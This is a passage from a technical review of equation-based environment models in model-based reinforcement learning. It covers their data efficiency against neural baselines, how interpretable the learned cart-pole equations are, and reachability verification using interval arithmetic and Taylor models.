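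The walking robot is the largest system in any of these studies. From 1,000 transitions, the formulas predicted its seven angles with an average error of 0.024 radians, while two neural networks trained on the same data had errors of 0.12 and 0.18. Formulas fitted to only 100 transitions had an error of 0.038. The angles are the easy part of the problem, because the next angle is almost exactly the current angle plus 0.03 times the velocity. A formula can express this in two terms, while a network has to approximate it with its weights. For the angular velocities, where the forces and the contact with the ground matter, the formulas were slightly worse than both networks, at 1.14 radians per second against 1.08 and 1.13. The comparison covers only prediction, since nobody used the formulas to make the robot walk.

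On the simulated pendulum, this time with the more accurate integration scheme, formulas learned from 100 noise-free transitions had an error of 0.018 radians in the angle. A small neural network trained on 1,000 transitions had an error of 0.068, even though its size was chosen using the test data, which favoured it. Derner and colleagues then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 radians to the angle and 0.4 radians per second to the velocity, about 1% of the scale of each. The formulas' error rose to 0.145 radians with 100 transitions and was still 0.028 with 1,000, so they would need more than ten times as much data to match their noise-free accuracy. The network was not tested on noisy data, so its accuracy may have fallen by a similar amount.

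The experiment on a real pendulum provides the most convincing evidence, because its data came from actual sensors. A computer applied random voltages to the motor for five seconds and recorded 100 samples, a third of which served as test data. Derner and colleagues fitted 30 models, kept the one with the lowest test error and computed a policy from it. The motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly, but the policy succeeded by swinging it back and forth to build up energy. Eight more swing-ups added about 400 samples, and refitting the model reduced its velocity error from 0.60 to 0.34 radians per second. In 50 trials with each model, the policy based on the refitted model earned clearly more reward. The experiment shows that 100 samples were enough to learn a usable equation model of this pendulum, but it did not test a neural model, so we don't know how many samples a network would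 have needed.

Kamienny and Lamprier ran the cleanest comparison with a neural model, using PETS for both agents. In their first test, a toy problem, an agent moves along a line. The reward has a peak at every whole number, and each peak is about 40% higher than its neighbour nearer the centre, so the best positions lie outside the region that random movement explores. Operon found the reward formula from 500 random transitions, and its agent behaved optimally after a single model update. The neural ensemble overfitted to the explored region, and its agent settled at a lower peak. This is a strong demonstration of extrapolation, but the permitted operators were arithmetic, sine, exponential and absolute value, exactly those the reward formula needs.

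The first experiment tested only prediction, on 50,000 random transitions from a version of the cart-pole with continuous pushes. The formulas matched the neural model's accuracy with about a hundredth of its training data. In the control experiment, run with three random seeds, the agent with equations solved the task after 20 interactions, or 0.4 seconds of simulated time. Both agents were given the true reward function and the rule for ending an episode. The hundredfold saving applies to prediction error, and the neural agent also solved the cart-pole while its model was still far from accurate.

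### Results with a pre-trained transformer

Gorodetskiy and colleagues used E2E to write the formulas and trained soft actor-critic (SAC), the model-free algorithm inside MBPO, entirely on transitions from the resulting model. They compared this agent with ordinary SAC, MBPO and DreamerV3 on the pendulum, Reacher and Car2d. In Car2d, a car that can only drive forwards has to park at a target.

On the pendulum and Reacher, the equation model reportedly learned faster than SAC and DreamerV3, but there is no similar report for MBPO. DreamerV3 needed about 40,000 transitions for a good score on the pendulum and 100,000 on Reacher. On Car2d, the equation model did not learn faster than SAC or MBPO, but it did learn faster than DreamerV3, which needed about 150,000 transitions. MBPO is the most informative comparison because it uses its model in nearly the same way, and the results give little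 reason to think that the equation model learns from less data than MBPO does.

Each curve is an average of three runs. The equation agent received the true reward function, whereas SAC and DreamerV3 learn about the reward only from experience. Some of the equation agent's advantage on the pendulum and Reacher may therefore be unrelated to its equations.

### Results with SINDy

Studies that use SINDy report the largest reductions in data. Arora and colleagues collected one short rollout in the real environment, fitted a SINDy model to it, and trained SAC in that model until the policy stopped improving. On the cart-pole, they alternated pushes to the left and right to keep the pole up long enough to collect 30 transitions. They tested four tasks with 10 seeds each.

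The pendulum experiment used 20 transitions and a library of 33 terms for each equation. With fewer measurements than unknowns, ordinary least squares has no unique solution. The version of SINDy used in the experiment adds a small penalty on large coefficients, which makes the solution unique, and then removes the terms with negligible weights. The result reportedly matched the true dynamics to four decimal places. This can work only when the data contain almost no noise and a few of the library terms describe the system exactly.

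Zolman and colleagues chose harder tasks and used much more initial data. Besides the swing-up, they tested Swimmer, a three-segment robot that moves through a viscous fluid, and a cylinder that rotates in a stream of fluid to reduce its drag. Their model-free baseline was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that discards its data after each round of updates.

| Task | Study | Real steps before the first fit | Saving over a model-free agent | Saving over a neural model |
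|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Arora and colleagues | 30 | 5× (SAC) | not reported |
| Inverted pendulum on a cart | Arora and colleagues | 30 | 15–375× (SAC) | 4–100× (MBPO) |
| Pendulum swing-up | Arora and colleagues | 20 | 60× (SAC) | 40× (MBPO) |
| Mountain Car | Arora and colleagues | 50 or 100 | 500× (SAC) | 200× (MBPO) |
| Cart-pole swing-up | Zolman and colleagues | 8,000 | 100× (PPO) | neural models failed |
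| Swimmer | Zolman and colleagues | 12,000 | 50× (PPO) | not tested |
| Rotating cylinder | Zolman and colleagues | 3,000 | 20× (PPO) | not tested |

The cart-pole has the smallest saving over SAC because its model was only approximate, so the policy needed two more episodes in the real environment. A cart-pole episode can last hundreds of steps once the pole stays up. SINDy recovered the exact law for Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. But the slope in Gym's version exerts a force proportional to cos 3x, and the library already contained that term, along with cos x, cos 2x and the matching sines, so SINDy had less to learn from the data.

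On the swing-up task, Zolman and colleagues ran 20 seeds per method. For a direct neural comparison, they replaced SINDy with five small networks in the same training loop. Neither this agent nor MB-MPO, an older method that also uses an ensemble of networks, learned the task with the available data. Zolman and colleagues suspect that both would have succeeded with much larger datasets. They took most of MB-MPO's settings from the half-cheetah task, so poor tuning may explain part of its failure. SINDy with only linear terms also failed, which shows that a small model is not enough by itself.

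For Swimmer, they trained a population of 20 policies and repeatedly replaced the worst with altered copies of the best. With simulated data from SINDy, the best policy earned nearly 30% more reward than the best PPO policy, using a fiftieth as much real data. However, PPO is known to perform poorly on this task, so using less data than PPO is easier here than on other tasks. The agent could not observe its reward directly, so they used SINDy to learn a substitute, which was roughly the forward velocity of the robot's front segment.

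Such savings matter for the cylinder because simulating the fluid for one policy update of 4,000 steps took more than four hours, while the SINDy model needed 12 seconds. One SINDy agent had reduced the drag by 8.7% after 4,600 real steps, while the best PPO agent reached 8.9% after 100,000. By 13,000 steps, half of the 20 SINDy agents had overtaken the best PPO agent, and some had reduced the drag by 11%, but the bottom quarter did badly. An early model can diverge and reward the wrong behaviour, and some policies never recover. If a quarter of all runs fail, there is a 42% chance that three runs will include no failures, so the studies with three seeds provide little evidence about reliability.

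*Learning from Less* (Dixit, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reports models of Mountain Car fitted to 75 transitions and of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad, fitted to 1,000. The agents that collected these transitions had already learned the tasks, and the counts exclude the data they learned from, which is most of the total. They chose 80% of the actions themselves and the rest at random. An agent that starts from nothing has no trained agent to collect data for it, and random actions rarely get the car out of the valley. The study does show that a new policy can learn from the fitted model alone. Training took 65,075 steps in the Mountain Car model, compared with 100,000 in the original environment, and 801,000 steps in the Lunar Lander model, compared with 1,000,000.

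Dixit and colleagues also found a much smaller gap between SINDy and neural networks. On Mountain Car, a network trained on a similar amount of data had a mean squared error of 4.45 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 3.11 × 10⁻⁶ for SINDy, so the network's typical error was only about 20% larger. They emphasize correlations above 0.99 between predicted and true states, but these correlations, like the pendulum's R², are high for any variable that changes little in one step.

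### Regret bounds

Theory offers a reason to expect savings from sparse equations. Maran, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Dynamical Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise*, analysed environments of the form

s′ = W φ(s, a) + η

Here φ(s, a) is a library of d terms, η is random noise, and each row of the unknown matrix W has at most d₀ nonzero entries. They measured an agent by its regret, the total return it loses over K episodes compared with the best possible policy. For an agent that knows the reward function, they proved that with high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of the order of

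H² χ p √(d₀ d K)

where H is the number of steps per episode, p is the number of state variables and χ depends on the noise. Dividing by K gives the average loss per episode, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The number of episodes needed to reach a given average loss is therefore proportional to d₀d. Earlier bounds, which did not use sparsity, grew linearly with d, and the corresponding number of episodes is proportional to d². If a library has 100 terms and the true equation uses 10 of them, sparsity reduces this number by a factor of 10.

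The bound requires noise that spreads out smoothly. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, χ is about 0.8/σ, so halving σ doubles the bound. Without noise, χ is infinite and the bound is uninformative. Most experiments in this field are noise-free simulations, so the theorem does not explain their results.

Maran and colleagues also covered libraries that cannot represent the dynamics exactly. If the best sparse equation is off by at most ξ, the regret bound gains a term of order H² p √d K ξ. This term grows linearly with K, so the bound no longer guarantees that the average loss goes to zero. Adding library terms reduces ξ but increases √d, so a larger library can make the guarantee worse if the new terms barely improve the fit.

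The algorithm with this guarantee is impractical because it relies on a regression method with no known efficient implementation. Maran and colleagues therefore built OSCAR, a practical version without a guarantee. It fits a SINDy model, draws random sets of coefficients consistent with the data, and trains SAC on simulated transitions from all the resulting models. The policy receives the coefficients as an extra input. During training, it also tries actions that would be best under a different set of coefficients, which encourages exploration where the models disagree.

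With 10 seeds per task, OSCAR learned faster than SAC, DreamerV3 and a plain combination of SINDy and SAC on the cart-pole swing-up and on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint. On Mountain Car, only OSCAR reached the goal. Its success there depended on how widely it varied the coefficients, because large variations slowed learning and small ones led to too little exploration.

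The Mountain Car result conflicts with that of Arora and colleagues, who combined SINDy with SAC and solved the same task with a small fraction of MBPO's data. A likely explanation is the amount of simulated training. Arora and colleagues trained in the model until the policy was optimal, while Maran and colleagues allowed five simulated episodes for each real one. The car earns its reward only at the top of the hill, and the policy has to reach it by chance. With an accurate model, the agent can make these attempts in simulation instead of in the real environment, but it still needs enough of them to find the reward.

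### When a more accurate model does not help

Prediction error is a poor guide to how well an agent will perform. Kamienny and Lamprier's neural agent solved the cart-pole despite a large model error, and they concluded that the task does not require a perfect understanding of the dynamics. To keep a pole upright, the agent mainly has to know which push counteracts the lean and roughly how strong its effect is. An agent whose model overestimates the effect of every push by a fifth still pushes in the right direction, and it observes the real state again before its next action. Zolman and colleagues' swing-up model was also good enough for its task, although its library of quadratic terms cannot represent the quotients in the true equations.

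A much more accurate model did not make the agent learn faster on the pendulum. Gorodetskiy and colleagues tested E2E there, first with its general-purpose weights and then with weights pre-trained on the pendulum, which recover the exact law. The pre-trained version predicted far better over several steps, but the agent's simulated rollouts started from real states and lasted only one or two steps, so the weaker model's errors had no time to accumulate.

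Rollout length may explain much of the difference between the studies. On the swing-up task, Zolman and colleagues trained on 160,000 simulated steps for every 1,000 real ones, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Arora and colleagues also trained on long simulated rollouts, and both groups report needing much less real data. MBPO keeps its rollouts short because neural models' errors build up over many steps. An equation model that is accurate over hundreds of steps can replace the environment for most of the training, but one used only for two-step predictions has less advantage over neural networks, which are already accurate enough at that length.

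Even a perfect model does not guarantee good plans. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which one action moves the agent along a chain towards a reward and every other action ends in a dead end. With A possible actions, a planner that tries m random sequences of n actions finds a useful one with probability

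1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ

With 10 actions available at each step, 1,000 randomly sampled action sequences have a 63% chance of including the best one when the planner looks three steps ahead, and about a one in ten million chance when it looks ten steps ahead. Real planners improve their search with a learned policy, but the number of possible sequences still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

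Chang and colleagues then compared TD-MPC2 with MR.Q, a recent algorithm that learns a neural model only to obtain useful internal features and does not plan with it. The two models were about equally accurate. Planning improved TD-MPC2 on nearly all tasks, but adding the same planner to MR.Q made it consistently worse. They traced the problem to the value function, the network that estimates the return beyond the planning horizon. This network is trained on actions that the policy would choose, but the planner also considers unusual actions, and the network greatly overestimates the return from some of them. Training several value networks and using the lowest estimate largely solved this. The resulting algorithm, MRS.Q, outperformed leading model-based and model-free methods across more than 50 tasks. Replacing the neural model with exact equations would not have removed the overestimation,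 because the error was in the value network.

### Comparisons with current neural methods

None of the equation-model studies described here tested TD-MPC2, MR.Q or MRS.Q. The newest neural baseline is DreamerV3, which both Gorodetskiy and colleagues and Maran and colleagues tested. It is a weak baseline on small tasks with a few physical variables. On Car2d, even plain SAC, which has no model, learned faster. The other comparisons use PPO, MB-MPO, PETS and MBPO, all published by 2019. The data savings of 4 to 200 times over MBPO are therefore relative to an older method, and the gap to the best neural agents of 2026 is unknown.

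The equation agents also start with information that the neural agents lack. Their designers choose operators or library terms that suit the physics, convert observations into convenient variables and usually supply the true reward function. This is reasonable for an engineer who knows the machine, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the data saving comes from the equations themselves. A network could use some of the same help. It could receive the angle as an input, predict only the change in each variable and use the known rule for positions, so that it had only the velocities to learn. On the walking robot, the formulas had no advantage for velocities.

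## Can a person read the learned equations?

A person can read the learned equations for the cart-pole, but it takes some algebra. Two papers print their equations in full. Both sets contain most of the right physics, with nearly the right coefficients. But some of the physics is written in an unfamiliar form, and both include small terms with no physical basis.

### The cart-pole model from safe exploration

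Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, used Operon to learn a cart-pole model for an agent that has to stay safe while it explores. They allowed arithmetic, sine and cosine. With F for the push in newtons, the equations are

x′ = x + 0.02v

θ′ = θ + 0.02ω

v′ = v + 0.019F − (0.001F sin(0.999θ) + 0.001) sin θ − 0.007 sin 2θ

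ω′ = ω − (0.029F + (0.001v + 0.002ω² + 0.001ω − 0.02) sin θ) cos θ + 0.3 cos(θ − 1.58)

The equations for x′ and θ′ are exact, and they even show how the simulator advances time. Facebook's *Source code for mtenv.envs.control.cartpole* implements two schemes, plain Euler and a variant that updates the velocities first and then uses the new values to move the cart and pole. Under the variant, the equation for θ′ would include F with a coefficient of about −0.0006. The learned equation has no F term, so the data came from plain Euler.

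Gravity is harder to find because it is split between two terms. A cosine shifted by π/2, or about 1.571, is a sine, so 0.3 cos(θ − 1.58) equals 0.3 sin(θ − 0.009). The bracket adds another 0.02 sin θ cos θ. Near upright, where cos θ is almost 1, the total is about 0.32 sin θ, and the simulator's constants give a coefficient of 0.316. When the pole is horizontal, the coefficient falls to 0.294 in the true equations and 0.30 in the learned ones. The match at horizontal may be luck. If episodes ended at 12 degrees, as in the standard benchmark, cos θ never dropped below 0.978, and the data contained almost no evidence about how to divide the coefficient between the two terms.

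The other large terms also have a physical meaning. In the learned equations, each newton of push changes the pole's angular velocity by −0.029, and the true value is −0.0293. The term −0.007 sin 2θ is the leaning pole's reaction on the cart, and its true coefficient is −0.0072. The term 0.002ω² is the centrifugal effect, and its true coefficient is 0.0015. Even 0.001F sin(0.999θ) sin θ has a physical basis, because a push accelerates the cart slightly less when the pole leans.

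A reader can find the spurious terms by checking symmetry. The same equation must hold for a cart-pole and its mirror image, so reversing the signs of v, θ, ω and F must reverse the sign of ω′. The terms with 0.001v and 0.001ω don't reverse, because each multiplies two quantities that change sign together. The cart's speed should not appear in the equation for ω′ anyway, since on a frictionless track the pole falls the same way whether the cart is still or rolling steadily. Both terms are tiny. At a speed of 2 metres per second and a lean of 0.2 radians, the term with 0.001v contributes 0.0004 radians per second, while a full push contributes 0.29.

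The shift of 0.009 also breaks the symmetry by moving the pole's balance point half a degree to one side. In the model, a perfectly upright, motionless pole therefore starts to fall without a push. The equation for v′ is missing a centrifugal term of about 0.001ω² sin θ.

### The cart-pole model learned with PETS

Kamienny and Lamprier also used Operon, and allowed powers as well. Their version of the task has continuous pushes. With p for the push as a fraction of 10 newtons, they obtained the exact rule for x′ and

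θ′ = θ + (0.02ω + 0.015) / cos(0.035ω) − 0.015

v′ = (1 + 0.002θ + 0.000234ωp) · (v + 0.195p − sin(0.015θ) + 0.0000323)

ω′ = cos(0.195θ) · (0.314θ + ω − 0.897p · (−0.031ω − 2.014) · (0.016ω − cos(1.053θ)) / (6.173 − 0.002θ))

In the last equation, the effect of a push has to be calculated from several constants. For an upright, motionless pole, the coefficient of p is −0.897 × 2.014 / 6.173 = −0.2927, which agrees with the true value to four decimal places. A push has less effect as the pole leans, and for small angles the true effect shrinks in proportion to 1 − 0.573θ². The two cosines, which contain the constants 1.053 and 0.195, together give 1 − (1.053² + 0.195²)θ²/2, which is the same to three decimals. The terms −0.031ω and 0.016ω have almost no effect, because multiplying out the brackets gives 0.031ω − 0.032ω.

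This table compares the main effects near upright, as changes per time step:

| Effect | True | Wang and Zhu | Kamienny and Lamprier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity on the pole, per radian of lean | 0.316 | 0.32 | 0.314 |
| Push on the pole, per newton | −0.0293 | −0.029 | −0.0293 |
| Push on the cart, per newton | 0.0195 | 0.019 | 0.0195 |
| Pole's reaction on the cart, per radian of lean | −0.0143 | −0.015 | −0.015 |
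| Centrifugal effect on the pole, multiplied by ω²θ | −0.0015 | −0.002 | absent |

The worst flaw is in the equation for θ′, which should be θ + 0.02ω. The learned version divides by cos(0.035ω), which is zero at an angular velocity of about 45 radians per second. A pole that starts near rest and falls while being pushed constantly reaches only about 3 radians per second before it passes 12 degrees, and at that speed the error is 0.0004 radians per step. At 40 radians per second, the model moves the pole by 4.8 radians in one step instead of 0.8. At 46, it moves the pole almost four turns backwards.

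### Where spurious terms come from

A search that rewards accuracy keeps any change that lowers the error on its data, even if the change makes no physical sense. The available operators also affect how readable the equations are. In Kamienny and Lamprier's toy problem, the true reward contains cos(2πs), where s is the agent's next position. Cosine was not an available operator, so the search used a sine shifted by 4.712 (3π/2). It also left a redundant |0| inside the sine.

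The rule for choosing a formula from the Pareto front can add further terms. In *Bayesian symbolic regression*, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025) generated data from the constant 31 plus noise and ran PySR with its default settings. PySR chose a more complex formula in all 12 combinations of noise level and sample size, because its rule selects a formula at a bend in the front, and the simplest formula is always at the end. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo's own tool found the constant every time. Users can avoid this problem by inspecting the whole front themselves.

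Algebraic simplification removes terms like |0|. *Improving Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression with Equality Graphs* (2025) describes a thorough method called equality saturation. It applies rewriting rules until one compact graph contains every equivalent version of a formula, then extracts the best one. According to *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025), equality saturation removed almost all redundant constants from the output of popular tools, while the algebra package SymPy sometimes added more.

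Exact algebra cannot turn cos(θ − 1.58) into sin θ, because they are not quite equal. De Franca, Virgolin and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science*, give a similar case from a competition they ran. Operon returned a complicated formula containing the constants 0.19 and 0.21, which simplified to the true law when both were changed to 0.2. For the cart-pole, a user could replace 1.58 with π/2, delete the terms with 0.001v and 0.001ω, refit the other constants, and keep the shorter version if it predicts new transitions equally well.

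Unit checks catch a different kind of error. Mower and colleagues learned formulas for the motor torques of a real seven-joint arm from its motion. For the first joint, with angular velocity ω and angular acceleration α, the result was

torque = α + ω(4.72 − ω²)

Acceleration and torque have different units, so the formula is consistent only if α has a hidden coefficient of exactly 1 kg·m². The search probably left out a constant near 1 to keep the formula short. A unit check is useful only if it also restricts the units of the constants. Otherwise cos(0.035ω) passes, because 0.035 could be in seconds.

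Limiting the operators is more drastic. Mower and colleagues excluded division, which would also have prevented the singularity in the cart-pole model. But the true cart-pole law contains a quotient, which the search would then have to approximate. A narrower rule that allows sine and cosine only of angles would have prevented the singularity without excluding division.

SINDy's formulas can be unreadable simply because they are long. Mower and colleagues gave it 49 inputs and all their squares and pairwise products, a library of 1,275 terms per joint. The models it fitted to the real arm were too long to print.

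A pre-trained transformer's formulas can be unreadable too. In experiments by Gorodetskiy and colleagues, the formulas resembled the true dynamics only when the transformer's training data came from the same environment. The unrecognisable formulas were still good enough to train an agent on the pendulum.

### Different formulas that fit equally well

Even a clean, short formula may be only one of many that fit. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo treat the choice as a question of probability. Given data D with N points, the probability that a formula m is the true one is proportional to exp(−L), where approximately

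L = −log p(D | m, ĉ) + ((k + 1)/2) log N − log p(m)

The first term measures how badly the formula fits with its best constants ĉ. The second penalizes its k constants, and the third depends on how plausible the formula was before anyone saw the data. With 1,000 data points, each extra constant adds about 3.5 to L, so it has to lower the first term by at least that much to be worth including. If two formulas differ in L by 1, the one with the lower L is only about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

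With plenty of data and little noise, all the probable formulas resemble the true law. As the noise increases, quite different formulas become about equally probable, and above a certain noise level no method can identify the true one from the data alone. Such a collection of rival formulas is called a Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses contradict each other about the same crime. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo write that such sets seem to be the norm in real datasets.

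In the two cart-pole models, for example, the gravity terms differ by about 3% to one side and 5% to the other at a lean of 0.2 radians. Gravity should have no effect on a pole hanging straight down, and Wang and Zhu's sine gives almost zero there. Kamienny and Lamprier's model is good for balancing but useless for a swing-up, because in that hanging position its 0.314θ, together with the cosine in front, changes the angular velocity by 0.8 radians per second in a single step. The cosine also removes 18% of the pole's existing angular velocity at every step.

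Comparing many formulas helps show which parts to trust. *rEGGression* (2025) presents a tool that lists the best formulas from one or more searches, filters them by pattern and counts how often a pattern occurs. A user could check whether the product of v and sin θ appears in most of the good cart-pole models or only in one. Agreement is weaker evidence when all the formulas come from the same narrow data, since they can share the same mistake.

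### What a reader can do with an imperfect formula

The signs of the coefficients are the easiest thing to check. Pushing the cart to the right must tip the pole to the left, so F needs a negative coefficient in the equation for ω′, and it has one in both models.

A reader can also find errors in a formula by checking extreme values. In the formula for the arm's first joint, the term ω(4.72 − ω²) looks like friction, but it changes sign above 2.17 radians per second. Friction would then drive the joint forwards, which is impossible, so an engineer should not use the formula above that speed.

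A reader can also notice when a formula leaves out an input. For the fifth joint, Mower and colleagues obtained a formula that sets torque to 0.146 times the joint's velocity, with no other terms. According to this formula, the motor needs no torque to start the joint moving or to hold it against gravity. The formula's relative error on new data was 0.48, still the second lowest of the seven methods compared. A reader could not have identified the missing effects from the error alone.

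A reader can combine the coefficients of a learned equation to recover physical quantities. In the true cart-pole equations, dividing gravity's effect on the pole by the effect of a one-newton push on the cart gives the total weight of the cart and pole, 10.8 newtons, which an engineer could check by weighing them. The same division gives 11.0 newtons for Wang and Zhu's model and 10.7 for Kamienny and Lamprier's.

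A reader can adapt the learned equations to some changes in the environment without new data. Facebook's cart-pole can vary gravity, the masses and the pole's length between tasks. If gravity halved, a reader could halve the gravity terms in either model and leave the rest alone. A heavier pole would be harder to account for, because its mass affects nearly every coefficient.

### Evidence from human readers

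Few studies have tested how well people understand formulas, and none of those described here used a learned environment model. Most research measures the formula's size instead. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) found that most researchers in the field equate interpretability with having few terms. Billa (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, counts coefficients or tree nodes because human judgements are hard to standardise. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) suggests that formulas may become hard to read beyond roughly 10 or 20 nodes. Both learned equations for ω′ have about 35 nodes.

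The largest survey is by Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*. They collected 334 responses, each with eight multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas. Some questions asked for the output at given inputs, and others asked about properties such as whether the function was bounded. They multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' confidence and fitted a score out of 100:

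score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n − 3.4f − 4.5c

Here ℓ is the number of nodes, n the number of operations, f the number of non-arithmetic operations such as sine, and c the number of times one of these is applied directly to another. Nesting carries the largest penalty. *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data* (2012) had reported a similar result. Its participants wrote out 25 expressions and rated longer and nested ones as harder to understand.

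Wang and Zhu's equation for ω′ scores about 53, and Kamienny and Lamprier's scores 56. The true law scores only 48 because it contains more sines and cosines. The survey's formulas were mostly smaller than these, so the exact numbers mean little. But the ranking shows that the score doesn't account for familiarity. A physicist would recognise the true law at once, but would have to work out the effect of a push in Kamienny and Lamprier's equation on paper.

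de Franca and colleagues did ask a specialist. An infectious disease expert rated formulas that forecast COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York, on a scale from strong distrust to strong trust. The winning tool produced a simple linear formula with one interaction. This was a single person, who also saw each formula's accuracy and plots of its predictions, so the ratings do not isolate the value of reading the formula. The organisers noted that comparing several models was difficult even for an expert.

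Language models could explain formulas to people who do not read mathematics easily. In *Evolving Explanations*, Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026) had one language model describe a formula in words and a second reconstruct the formula from the description. If the reconstruction gave different numbers, the first model tried again in more detail. The procedure succeeded in 84% of 250 runs with a small model, Llama 3 8B, on formulas of 3 to 17 nodes. A description can pass this test even if the formula fits the data poorly. On one dataset, 90% of runs passed although the formulas explained at most 30% of the variance. Mayrhuber and colleagues left testing with human readers to future work.

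## Why is an equation model easier to verify than a neural one?

An equation model is easier to verify mainly because it is small. A verification tool has to bound every nonlinear operation in every step of a rollout. The cart-pole formulas that Wang and Zhu learned contain 11 such operations per step, while even a modest neural model contains hundreds. Formulas also allow more methods of proof. The advantage has shrunk as tools for verifying neural networks have improved, and much of it disappears when the controller is also a neural network.

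### What a proof has to cover

Verification here means proving that every rollout of a model and its controller, from every allowed starting state, stays out of the unsafe states. For the cart-pole, the allowed starting states might be those within 0.05 of zero in each of the four variables, and the unsafe states might be those where the pole leans more than 12 degrees. The proof applies to the model and does not show that the real cart behaves like the model.

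Simulation cannot show that a controller is safe from every start, because it tests a finite number of starts out of infinitely many. If one start in 10,000 leads to a crash, 1,000 random simulations have a 90% chance of finding no crash. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) used five existing safe-learning methods to train controllers to keep a simulated car in its lane, then ran each controller from 10 million random starts. Every controller stayed safe from more than 99.9% of the starts, but none stayed safe from all of them.

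Failures can also occur in states that random sampling rarely reaches. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of an annual competition for verification tools, in which two tools disproved the safety of a double-pendulum controller by starting all four state variables at their highest allowed values. A random start has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling in the top tenth of all four ranges.

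Reachability analysis starts from the set of allowed initial states and computes the set of states the system can be in after one step, then after two, and so on. The exact reachable set rarely has a simple description, so tools compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain it. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to bound one step, use the result as the starting set for the next, and collect the sets into a tube. If the tube avoids the unsafe states, so does every rollout. If it touches them, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states that no rollout reaches. Most of the work in verification therefore goes into keeping the sets tight, meaning close to the exact reachable sets.

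### Interval arithmetic

The simplest over-approximation gives each variable a lower and an upper bound, and calculates with these intervals instead of numbers:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

For a product of values in [a, b] and [c, d], the bounds are the smallest and largest of ac, ad, bc and bd. These rules are fast, and their bounds always contain the true range, but they can be very loose. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, so is x², and the subtraction rule gives [−1, 1] for x − x². The true range is [0, 0.25]. Reaching −1 would require x to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second, which interval arithmetic allows because it treats the two terms as independent.

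Splitting the range into ten equal pieces shrinks the combined bound to [−0.1, 0.35], but ten pieces for each of the cart-pole's four variables make 10,000 boxes. Rewriting the formula as 0.25 − (x − 0.5)² also tightens the bound. In this form x appears only once, so interval arithmetic gives exactly [0, 0.25].

A second kind of looseness arises with several variables, because independent bounds always describe a box with sides parallel to the axes. Suppose the starting set is a square and each step turns it by 45 degrees. The smallest box around the turned square is √2 times as wide. If the analysis draws a new box after every step, the width grows by √2 each time and reaches (√2)¹⁰ = 32 times the original after ten steps, even though the true set stays the same size. This growth, called the wrapping effect, is common in mechanical systems such as a swinging pendulum, whose angle and velocity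 trace a loop when plotted against each other.

Both problems affect the cart-pole. Near upright, and leaving out the cart's own motion, the pole approximately follows

θ′ = θ + 0.02ω

ω′ = ω + 0.316θ − 0.0293F

Suppose the controller pushes with F = 20θ + 5ω newtons. Any lean then eventually shrinks by about 7% per step. Interval arithmetic on the formulas as written gives boxes that eventually grow by 23% per step, because θ and ω appear again inside F. Collecting the terms first gives ω′ = 0.8535ω − 0.27θ and reduces the growth to 3% per step. The box still widens roughly 20-fold in two seconds, so interval arithmetic alone cannot show that this controller balances the pole.

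Having equations is not enough to make a model easy to verify. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) ran immrax, an interval-based tool, on the known equations of a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers). In up to 95% of runs, it returned infinitely large sets. The bounds remained loose even when Shen and Chou split each starting set into 64 parts.

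### Taylor models

A Taylor model keeps track of how each quantity depends on the starting state. It represents a function f on a set X by a polynomial p and a remainder interval I, such that

f(x) ∈ p(x) + I for every x in X

The polynomial preserves the dependencies between variables, and the interval bounds the remainder. For x − x², substituting x = 0.5 + y gives 0.25 − y² with no remainder, and the range is exact.

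For the turning square, let the starting coordinates be z₁ and z₂, each between −1 and 1. After one step, the coordinates are 0.707z₁ − 0.707z₂ and 0.707z₁ + 0.707z₂. After two, they are −z₂ and z₁, which describe the original square again. The analysis never encloses the set in a new box, so after ten steps the set is exactly as wide as at the start. The same method works for the cart-pole controller. The lean after any number of steps is a linear function of the starting lean and velocity, and its coefficients shrink towards zero as the steps continue.

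A Taylor model represents a sine as a polynomial plus a remainder that bounds the error. For angles within 0.2 radians of zero, sin θ differs from θ − θ³/6 by less than 0.000003. For angles within 2 radians of zero, the guaranteed bound on the difference is 0.27. Taylor models are therefore very accurate on small sets and poor on large ones, unless the tool uses a higher-order polynomial or splits the set.

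Flow*, a widely used tool, applies Taylor models to differential equations. To follow dx/dt = f(x) over a short time, it starts from the initial state x₀ and repeatedly computes

gⱼ₊₁(τ) = x₀ + ∫₀^τ f(gⱼ(s)) ds

For dx/dt = x, the first two rounds give x₀(1 + τ) and x₀(1 + τ + τ²/2), so each round adds the next term of the exact solution. Flow* then picks a candidate remainder interval and applies the integral once more to the polynomial plus that interval. If the new remainder fits inside the candidate, the true solution is guaranteed to lie within the bounds. Otherwise, Flow* enlarges the candidate and repeats the check.

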